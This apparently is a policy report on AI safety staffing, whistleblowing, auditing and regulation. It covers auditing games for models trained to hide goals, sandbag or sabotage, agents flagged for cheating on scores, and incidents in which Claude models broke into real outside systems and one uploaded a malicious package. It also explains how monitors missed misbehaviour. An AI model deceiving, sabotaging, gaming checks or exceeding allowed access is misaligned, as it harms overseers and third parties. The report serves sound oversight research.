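In their letter, the researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with such experts. A research leader told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators the following month.

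Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have expressed this agreement whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company will have to prove over time that staff can criticise it without harming their careers. He also accepts that if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, legal and ethical constraints may make it hard to publish those grounds.

Casar and the other House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer.

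Anyone judging between the two accounts would need to read the policies in force that summer, the instructions given to Korbak and Balesni, the findings of OpenAI's investigation and whatever remains of the messages. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the researchers wrote to, could ask for all of this.

### Reliance on one contact, and rules for talking to evaluators

METR had finished its report before Korbak lost his job, so his dismissal couldn't interrupt the main investigation, but it could make later work harder. METR and Redwood had found gaps in the transcripts and relied on OpenAI to fill them. A technical contact would remember which files the investigators had requested, which were hard to find and which answers were uncertain. His replacement can search Slack for this information but can't recover Signal messages that have disappeared.

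OpenAI and METR could reduce this risk by each naming two contacts and keeping a shared log of every request, answer and file. The log would preserve knowledge when someone left. If a company suspected a contact of revealing too much, it could check what they had sent, and a contact who had followed the rules could use the log to prove it.

A contact needs this protection because his job can make him look like a source of leaks. He has to give outsiders enough information to do their work, while others in the company want to keep its designs secret. If nobody has decided in writing what he may share, a helpful answer may later look like misconduct.

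OpenAI and the researchers disagree even about whether clear rules existed. They may have been thinking of different rules, since a company can have a clear general policy on secrets without deciding how it applies to an investigator who needs to understand an attack. The researchers describe the Hugging Face inquiry as unprecedented, so staff would have had few earlier cases to guide them.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research has a more definite rule. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved for interviews approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

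An OpenAI employee therefore has less need to guess what Apollo will do, which meets part of the researchers' demand. But she can't use this route to report a problem in confidence, because OpenAI will learn that she wants to talk. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employee interviews help outsiders find what they have missed. She also objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could have seen staff discussing problems.

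Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR and tells them which subjects to avoid. This seems better because employees can decide for themselves whether a conversation is allowed. They would still need someone to ask about doubtful cases, and a written answer they could keep.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement after leaving

A company can no longer fire a former employee for speaking, but she may still be bound by agreements she signed. A confidentiality agreement restricts the disclosure of company information, while a non-disparagement agreement restricts criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. The engineer could break a non-disparagement agreement by writing that her old company takes monitoring too lightly, even if she didn't mention any alerts.

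OpenAI used to back such agreements with unusual financial pressure. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in the US Congress, wrote to Altman in 2024 that the company had routinely included lifelong non-disparagement clauses. Former employees who criticised the company stood to lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for some was most of what they owned.

After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI reversed this policy. It said it hadn't cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't, and it released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations unless the obligations were mutual. A new standard contract alone wouldn't have helped people who had already left. Their confidentiality obligations remained.

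The reversal didn't satisfy everyone. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), an Associated Press report, describes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI workers asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

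In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). SEC rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone, including former employees, from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the agency. These rules could protect a report that a company misled investors about safety, but they wouldn't protect a report about a dangerous model if the company had told investors the truth about it.

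### Whistleblower protection for people who have left

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who report certain dangers from advanced AI. It applies to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers as well as those who report violations of the law.

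| Law or bill | Protected reports | Does it cover people who have left? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | To the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Not expressly. Someone fired for an earlier report can challenge the dismissal, but protection for a first report made after leaving is less certain |
| EU whistleblower directive | Through the company, to an authority, or in some circumstances to the public | Yes, for information gained at work before they left |
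| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Inside the company, to federal authorities or to Congress | Apparently, because its ban on retaliation extends beyond the end of employment |
| US trade secrets law | In confidence to a government official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of law | Yes, because it applies to any individual |

The gap in SB 53 could matter a great deal for safety staff. Many people understand how serious a problem was only after they leave, perhaps when they read about an incident and recognise the cause. Under the EU directive, an engineer who had worked in Dublin could report it then. If her counterpart in San Francisco suspected a violation, US trade secrets law would protect her, but mainly from liability for disclosing a secret. It wouldn't stop her old employer from giving her a bad reference.

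Federal legislation could also weaken state laws. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill that would cancel most of the flagship AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. He says Anthropic had circulated the draft. The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for staff survived.

SB 53 doesn't list METR or Apollo among the people an employee may report to, because they are private organisations. The EU directive protects public disclosure mainly when earlier reports have failed, when the danger is urgent, or when reporting to an authority would be risky or pointless. A current or former employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator therefore depends largely on what the company permits. The company could promise in its agreement with the evaluator not to enforce confidentiality terms against anyone, including former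 staff, who gives the evaluator safety information in confidence.

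## What auditors find without inside knowledge

When nobody who built a model is available to explain it, an auditor has to find its faults by studying the model and whatever records the company will share. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well this works. They train a flaw into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell whether the auditors succeeded, which nobody can do with certainty in an ordinary audit.

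### Anthropic's blind auditing exercise

The best-known auditing game comes from a March 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they prepared the model. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained it to put high scores ahead of what people wanted, and then to hide this aim when asked about it. The preparation took several months.

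Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send questions and read the answers, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that audits of this kind took teams "a few days".

The fourth team had neither weights nor data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed more. It plausibly failed because a recipe with chocolate in it looks like any other recipe, whereas dozens of training documents about the tastes of reward models immediately look odd. Anthropic's later work on this game indirectly supports that explanation, because the AI agents playing it depended on tools for searching the training data and for reading the model's internal activity.

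Marks also described a technique that requires no knowledge of how the company trained the model. Auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its aim only when speaking as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed that aim.

One model and four teams are too few to establish how often auditors succeed in general, but a later game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, also suggests that access matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) couldn't identify the sandbagging models through questioning alone. That is discouraging, because most outside evaluators still have roughly the same access as the team that failed in the earlier game.

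### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three of them:

| Agent | Task | Result | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden aim in the game by Marks and colleagues | Succeeded in 13% of attempts alone, and 42% when Anthropic combined many agents | Supply the training data and tools |
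| Test builder | Write a test for a particular behaviour | Told models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs | Name the behaviour |
| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of probing conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | Read the suspicious conversations |

Because the investigator tended to fixate on its first idea, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the aim about 75% of the time. However, somebody would have to recognise the correct report among the ten, and agents built on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes. The 42% figure may also overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used for testing.

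#### AuditBench

In February 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released a much larger set of games. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a model in four different ways, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each one:

1. The agent receives an instruction to find the planted behaviour. It can chat with the model, and usually has one extra tool.
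2. It asks questions, changes the model's instructions and follows up on odd answers.
3. It uses the tool to look for clues, forms a hypothesis and tests it with new questions.
4. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it narrows its findings to ten guesses.
5. Another model compares the guesses with the truth, and counts a success if any of the ten is right.

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, an agent that could only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. It found it in 8 of 16 when it also had a tool that sorts the model's internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool showed activity related to AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy.

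Most tools for reading internal activity helped much less than this. The best ones used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts:

| Extra tool | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| A second model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| None | 35.5% |
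| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt the agents' audits because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. An experienced auditor might have learned to distrust such confessions. In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A tool pointed to programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

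Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Even the 58% is generous, because an agent counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and a safety team would have to check all ten. However, Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent would probably do better.

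### An audit with and without a person

Anthropic researchers have also tested the audit the company carries out before releasing a model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones, so the auditor could fail by raising a false alarm as well as by missing a saboteur. Petri tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and co-author Samuel Bowman then had two hours to work out which were saboteurs.

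Bowman correctly identified all five models. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The software almost always scored and summarised individual conversations correctly, but it lost the evidence for the other two when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall report. If ten of a model's 2,000 conversations contain outright sabotage and score 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. Bowman succeeded because he read the highest-scoring conversations himself. He found many incriminating examples among those the software had rated as bizarre.

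Treutlein and colleagues made the game hard in one respect, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. If the comparison had been with a released model, the software would have caught all three saboteurs by itself. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about models that conceal sabotage.

Bowman does a similar job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. He didn't know which models were saboteurs, but he had read many such transcripts. The exercise is therefore good evidence of how well an experienced auditor can do with an agent, but it doesn't show how well a successor would do in their first month.

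### Automated researchers and ten known failures

When an auditor finds a fault, the person who knew how to fix it may have left. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix such faults. It covered ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and inventing unsupported claims.

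For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score from a separate evaluator and shared the outcome with the other agents.

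The best method for each of the ten failures improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

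Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The scoring widened the gap further, since a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on just one of the main tests. Agents could see this and repair their methods, which wasn't possible for a person who had submitted a single idea.

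The monitors also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a better score. None of the methods reported as the best involved confirmed cheating.

The study suggests that a company could recover quickly from losing someone who repaired well-understood faults. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers. But people had already named each failure and chosen ways to measure it. The study didn't attempt to automate the work of a specialist who suspects a new kind of failure for which no test exists.

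### What can stand in for a missing specialist

Access to a model's weights and training data has the clearest support as a substitute for inside knowledge. Outsiders with this access found an aim that the model had learned to hide, without help from the people who had put it there. If a company loses the engineers who trained a model but keeps the training data and saved versions of the model, a capable auditor can recover some of what the engineers knew. If the company deletes the data to save storage, or nobody can say which dataset belongs to which model, its own staff could be in much the same position as the team that failed.

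Documented methods can replace some of the inside knowledge that leaves with safety staff. A successor can copy the practice of having a model write the user's next message, or run Petri on the first day with the predecessor's settings. The predecessor's sense of which results deserve a second look is harder to copy. A written rule such as "always read the 50 highest-scoring conversations in full" would preserve some of that judgment, and would also have helped with the two saboteurs that the software missed in the January audit.

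Prior knowledge is the hardest thing to replace, though written knowledge helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research from their system, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%. In a separate comparison, stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered the figure from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition was run only once, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The agents were in much the same position as a new employee, because they began each round with no memory of the last one beyond a file of notes.

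Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference. This may be because they could already read the literature that such ideas draw on. They couldn't learn an engineer's unwritten knowledge of her company's systems that way, so the result doesn't suggest that the company could do without her.

These experiments concern faults in a model. None tests whether an auditor can discover that an alert threshold was meant to be temporary or that an exception should have expired when an experiment ended. Looking inside the model wouldn't reveal either fact, because that information is in the company's records or in somebody's memory.

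### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can often read, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also leaves open whether tools that help find planted behaviours help find natural ones.

A badly made test model can also make a good tool look useless. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour in published test models had often damaged the models' general abilities. They retrained 80 of these models more carefully. In those that recovered most of their abilities, one common tool for reading internal activity also became better at revealing the hidden rule. A company choosing tools for a depleted team should first try them on several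 kinds of model.

Researchers can avoid this problem by auditing ordinary models, but then they have no list of known faults to check their findings against. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) describes an automated audit of Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave the models reasons to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they were overeager, but nobody knows what share of their faults the audit found.

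Incidents involving Anthropic's models suggest that audits before release can miss serious misalignment. The company investigated four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic says its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

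The auditors had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. In hindsight, this was an obvious thing to test, and an agent could have run the exercise thousands of times if anybody had thought to ask for it. Anthropic has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also needed people to judge its search results and its models' claims. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts relied on agents and missed a group of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed these in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. In July, the company had largely accepted the models' written claims that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5 after more careful tests. The model kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were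 real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Auditors from the same developer

In a later, much wider search for similar incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But a Claude model may share the faults of the Claude model it is checking, especially if the two had similar training. For example, both might accept the same poor excuse for a reckless action.

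Some evidence suggests that what an auditor reads also matters. Mythos 5 dismissed many signs that it was on the real internet. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same signs without the earlier reasoning. One of the company's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning. An auditor from the same developer can therefore still be useful if it judges the actions before reading the explanation. This wouldn't help with a fault that both models have regardless of what they read.

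A model from another developer is less likely to share such a fault. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out scientific research, used Claude models to insert false claims into reports and deliberately used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to look for them. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models in 2025, and Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

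Trade secrets would make such an exchange harder to arrange for internal models. An outside evaluator with access to both companies' models could use one to audit the other, but a person would still have to decide which findings to believe. Almost all the successful auditing games described here took place at Anthropic or used its models, so repeating them elsewhere, with auditors who had never worked there, would be especially informative.

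## What AI laws require on monitoring and audit

Outside auditors have mostly worked at AI companies by invitation, but from January 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to DLA Piper (2026). The European Union already has rules on monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reports, and California and New York have laws on safety frameworks and incidents. None of these laws specifically addresses the resignation of safety staff, but some impose duties that a resignation can trigger.

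| Rules | Who must comply | Main duty | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Their developers | Assess and monitor risks, use outside evaluators in most cases, report serious incidents | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers, and organisations that use the systems | Monitor how the system performs in use | December 2027 or August 2028 | As above |
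| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Follow a published safety framework, report incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Auditors and a state agency | Register auditors and set standards for them | SB 813's main deadline is January 2028 | None for a developer that has no audit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
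| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | September 2026 | None |

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of a voluntary code. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies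 with the act.

Commitment 8 of the code deals with responsibility, and resembles the three lines model. A company has to assign four duties:

| Duty | Usual holder under the code |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Own and manage the risks | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitor that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
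| Give the board assurance that it is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, presumes that a company with this arrangement has met the duty. A company that uses a different arrangement has to justify it. Mia Glaese runs both research and safety at OpenAI, so she couldn't be the executive in the third row under the usual arrangement, but OpenAI may have given that role to someone else.

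The company must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, along with "access to information and knowledge". A new head of monitoring who has a budget but can't find out why her predecessor set the alert threshold at 80 arguably lacks that access. The code doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, so it is hard to predict whether the AI Office would agree.

#### Monitoring and outside evaluation

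The code requires a company to monitor a model from the day it puts the model on the market until it withdraws it. Possible methods include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and reading chains of thought that outsiders can't see. If the company builds its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products.

A model used only by the company's own staff is never on the market, so this duty doesn't apply to it. The company must still assess the model's risks during development, but the code has no detailed rules for monitoring the model's daily activity. The closest the code comes to a duty to read the alert queue is a provision for a security team that responds promptly to alerts from intrusion-detection tools. The code counts AI models among possible insider threats, so this provision would cover some misbehaving agents, but probably not one that quietly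 cheats on its task.

Before a company markets a model, it generally needs outside evaluators as well as its own. It can do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The outside evaluators must be independent of the company in finances, operations and management. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

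After release, the company also has to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable marketed version, that version's chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The publication terms are better than many that evaluators have negotiated for themselves. However, evaluators get access to the model and not to the company's offices, so they could discover that a model hides its mistakes without learning whether anyone inside the company would notice.

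#### Incidents and records

A company must file its first incident report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

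The reporting deadline is counted from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Had it made the connection in September, the five days would have started then. A company whose monitoring team has shrunk may therefore learn of each incident later than it used to and still report every one on time.

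The code's rules on records would help a successor more. The company must keep incident records for at least five years and technical documentation, including detailed descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards, for ten. It must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk management. But it needn't store these decisions in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks, which works as long as the people who made them can still say where they were recorded.

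#### The Commission's powers

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% would be €600 million, far more than any of the state penalties.

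The Commission also needs its own experts for enforcement. When it published the code in July 2025, the people who had led the drafting urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay and recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute. They praised the existing staff but warned that, because of urgent deadlines, nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A regulator in that position would find it hard to judge whether a company's new safety team understood its own monitors.

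### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and education. The developer of a tool that screens job applicants, for example, must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The developer must also have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

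The employer that uses the tool has to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the clearest staffing rule in any of these laws. If the only trained person leaves, the employer is in breach until it trains or hires another, even if the software works perfectly. It doesn't have to report the vacancy to a regulator, so the regulator would usually find out only by inspecting.

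The rule doesn't yet apply to these systems. The EU postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

### California, New York and Illinois

Illinois's frontier AI safety law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws place their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

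SB 53 requires such a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers its internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act and SB 315 set a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours.

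The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines an incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the act defines as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but this doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and grew out of an evaluation, so lawyers could argue about whether a developer would have to report a similar attack.

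SB 315 also defines "deploy" more narrowly than most writing on AI audits does, covering only models that a developer makes available to others. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it gives only to its employees. Instead, a large developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement.

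#### The Illinois audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Advocates had also wanted outside audits in the two earlier laws but didn't get them, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts. The act has fairly detailed terms for the auditor:

| Subject | Rule in SB 315 | Remaining weakness |
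|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result | The company chooses the auditor, and can choose another next year |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety | No public body checks this beforehand |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | The company can forbid note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises |
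| Publication | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | The company makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them |

The independence rule permits an auditor to charge a fee, but it would exclude an evaluator that the developer partly owns. The audit report must also list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest. A former employee who still holds the developer's shares could apparently take part, but the report would have to disclose the conflict.

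Restrictions on notes could make it hard for an auditor to remember a year later which answers seemed doubtful. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but this record helps only if it includes those doubts.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, so what she can test depends largely on what the developer wrote in its framework. She can check a promise that staff will answer severe alerts within 30 minutes against the logs, but a promise of "appropriate monitoring" gives her much less to test. Developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

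One provision particularly relevant to departures requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. To do this properly, the auditor has to find out who holds each post and what they have the power to stop.

#### California's registry of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" for their expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must, among other things, convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Each designated organisation will later submit a yearly report. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards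 for independence, transparency and integrity.

Neither law appears to oblige a frontier developer to hire anyone. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification. If a certified model injured somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped this presumption. Under it, a certificate issued before half the safety team resigned might still have protected the company afterwards.

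Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo an audit but will not vet the auditors. A developer could meet this requirement by hiring an organisation designated by California, which will vet auditors but not require frontier developers to use them. If Illinois revises its law, it could require auditors to have California's designation.

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board committee, which can decide whether to act.

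The accord is right to include an auditor and a committee, since each could check what executives say about safety. How well they work will depend on terms such as who may choose the auditor and what the auditor may publish, which the other laws at least partly settle.

Congress has been slower than the states. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for advanced models. It hadn't become law when the companies signed the accord. The bill focuses on what models can do, so it wouldn't by itself show whether anyone at a company was reading the alerts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a de facto national framework emerging from state laws instead of federal law.

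A developer could comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following future federal rules that the state designates as equivalent, but only if those rules also require independent audits. Congress could still override the state laws altogether, as a leaked draft bill proposed.

### Three resignations in one month

Suppose an AI developer loses its head of safety and both her deputies in September 2028. The company sells its models in Europe and the United States, is large enough for all the frontier rules to apply, and has signed the EU code and the White House accord. It also sells a recruitment tool in Europe.

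The head of safety was the executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. One deputy led tests for dangerous capabilities. The other ran monitoring of internal agents and was one of three contacts the company had to name in a filing with Illinois. Under the safety framework, the head of safety approves every release and staff answer severe alerts within 30 minutes.

| Rules | Who must hear about it | What the company must update | What an auditor or inspector could find |
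|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Nobody about the resignations themselves. The AI Office receives any updated framework | The framework, if the division of duties changes, and the model report, if the safety argument no longer holds | A duty without a holder, or an evaluation team without the right expertise |
| EU high-risk rules | Nobody | The accountability framework, if it names the people who left | Nobody competent monitoring the recruitment tool |
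| SB 53 | Nobody | The published framework, if the company changes it materially | No outside audit required. The state could find that a release went ahead without the promised sign-off |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Nothing | Only what the company hires an auditor to examine |
| RAISE Act | Nobody, unless a contact named in a state filing has left | Much the same as under SB 53 | Much the same as under SB 53 |
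| SB 315 | The state emergency agency, because a named contact has left | The filing, and the published framework if it changes materially | Senior posts that are vacant, or whose holders lack the power to act |
| White House accord | Nobody by law | Nothing by law | Weak internal controls |

In Europe, the company's obligations depend largely on how it fills the gap. If it appoints an interim head with the same duties, the framework may remain accurate without changes. If it moves safety under the head of research, the framework's account of who is responsible becomes wrong. The company would have to correct it, explain how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would then at least know that the executive now responsible for safety also runs research.

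Under the code, the company would also have to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and safeguards that have become less effective. They don't include resignations, and neither does the list of events that Brundage and colleagues think should prompt a new review. But a monitor whose alerts nobody can interpret is a less effective safeguard, so the company should reassess at once, though it could wait up to a year if it disagreed.

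A company could remove this doubt in advance through its model report, the safety report it gives the AI Office. The company has to describe in it foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. One condition could be that fewer than two people with six months' experience are available to review severe alerts. The September resignations would then give the company clear grounds to update the report. A company could choose to do this under the current code.

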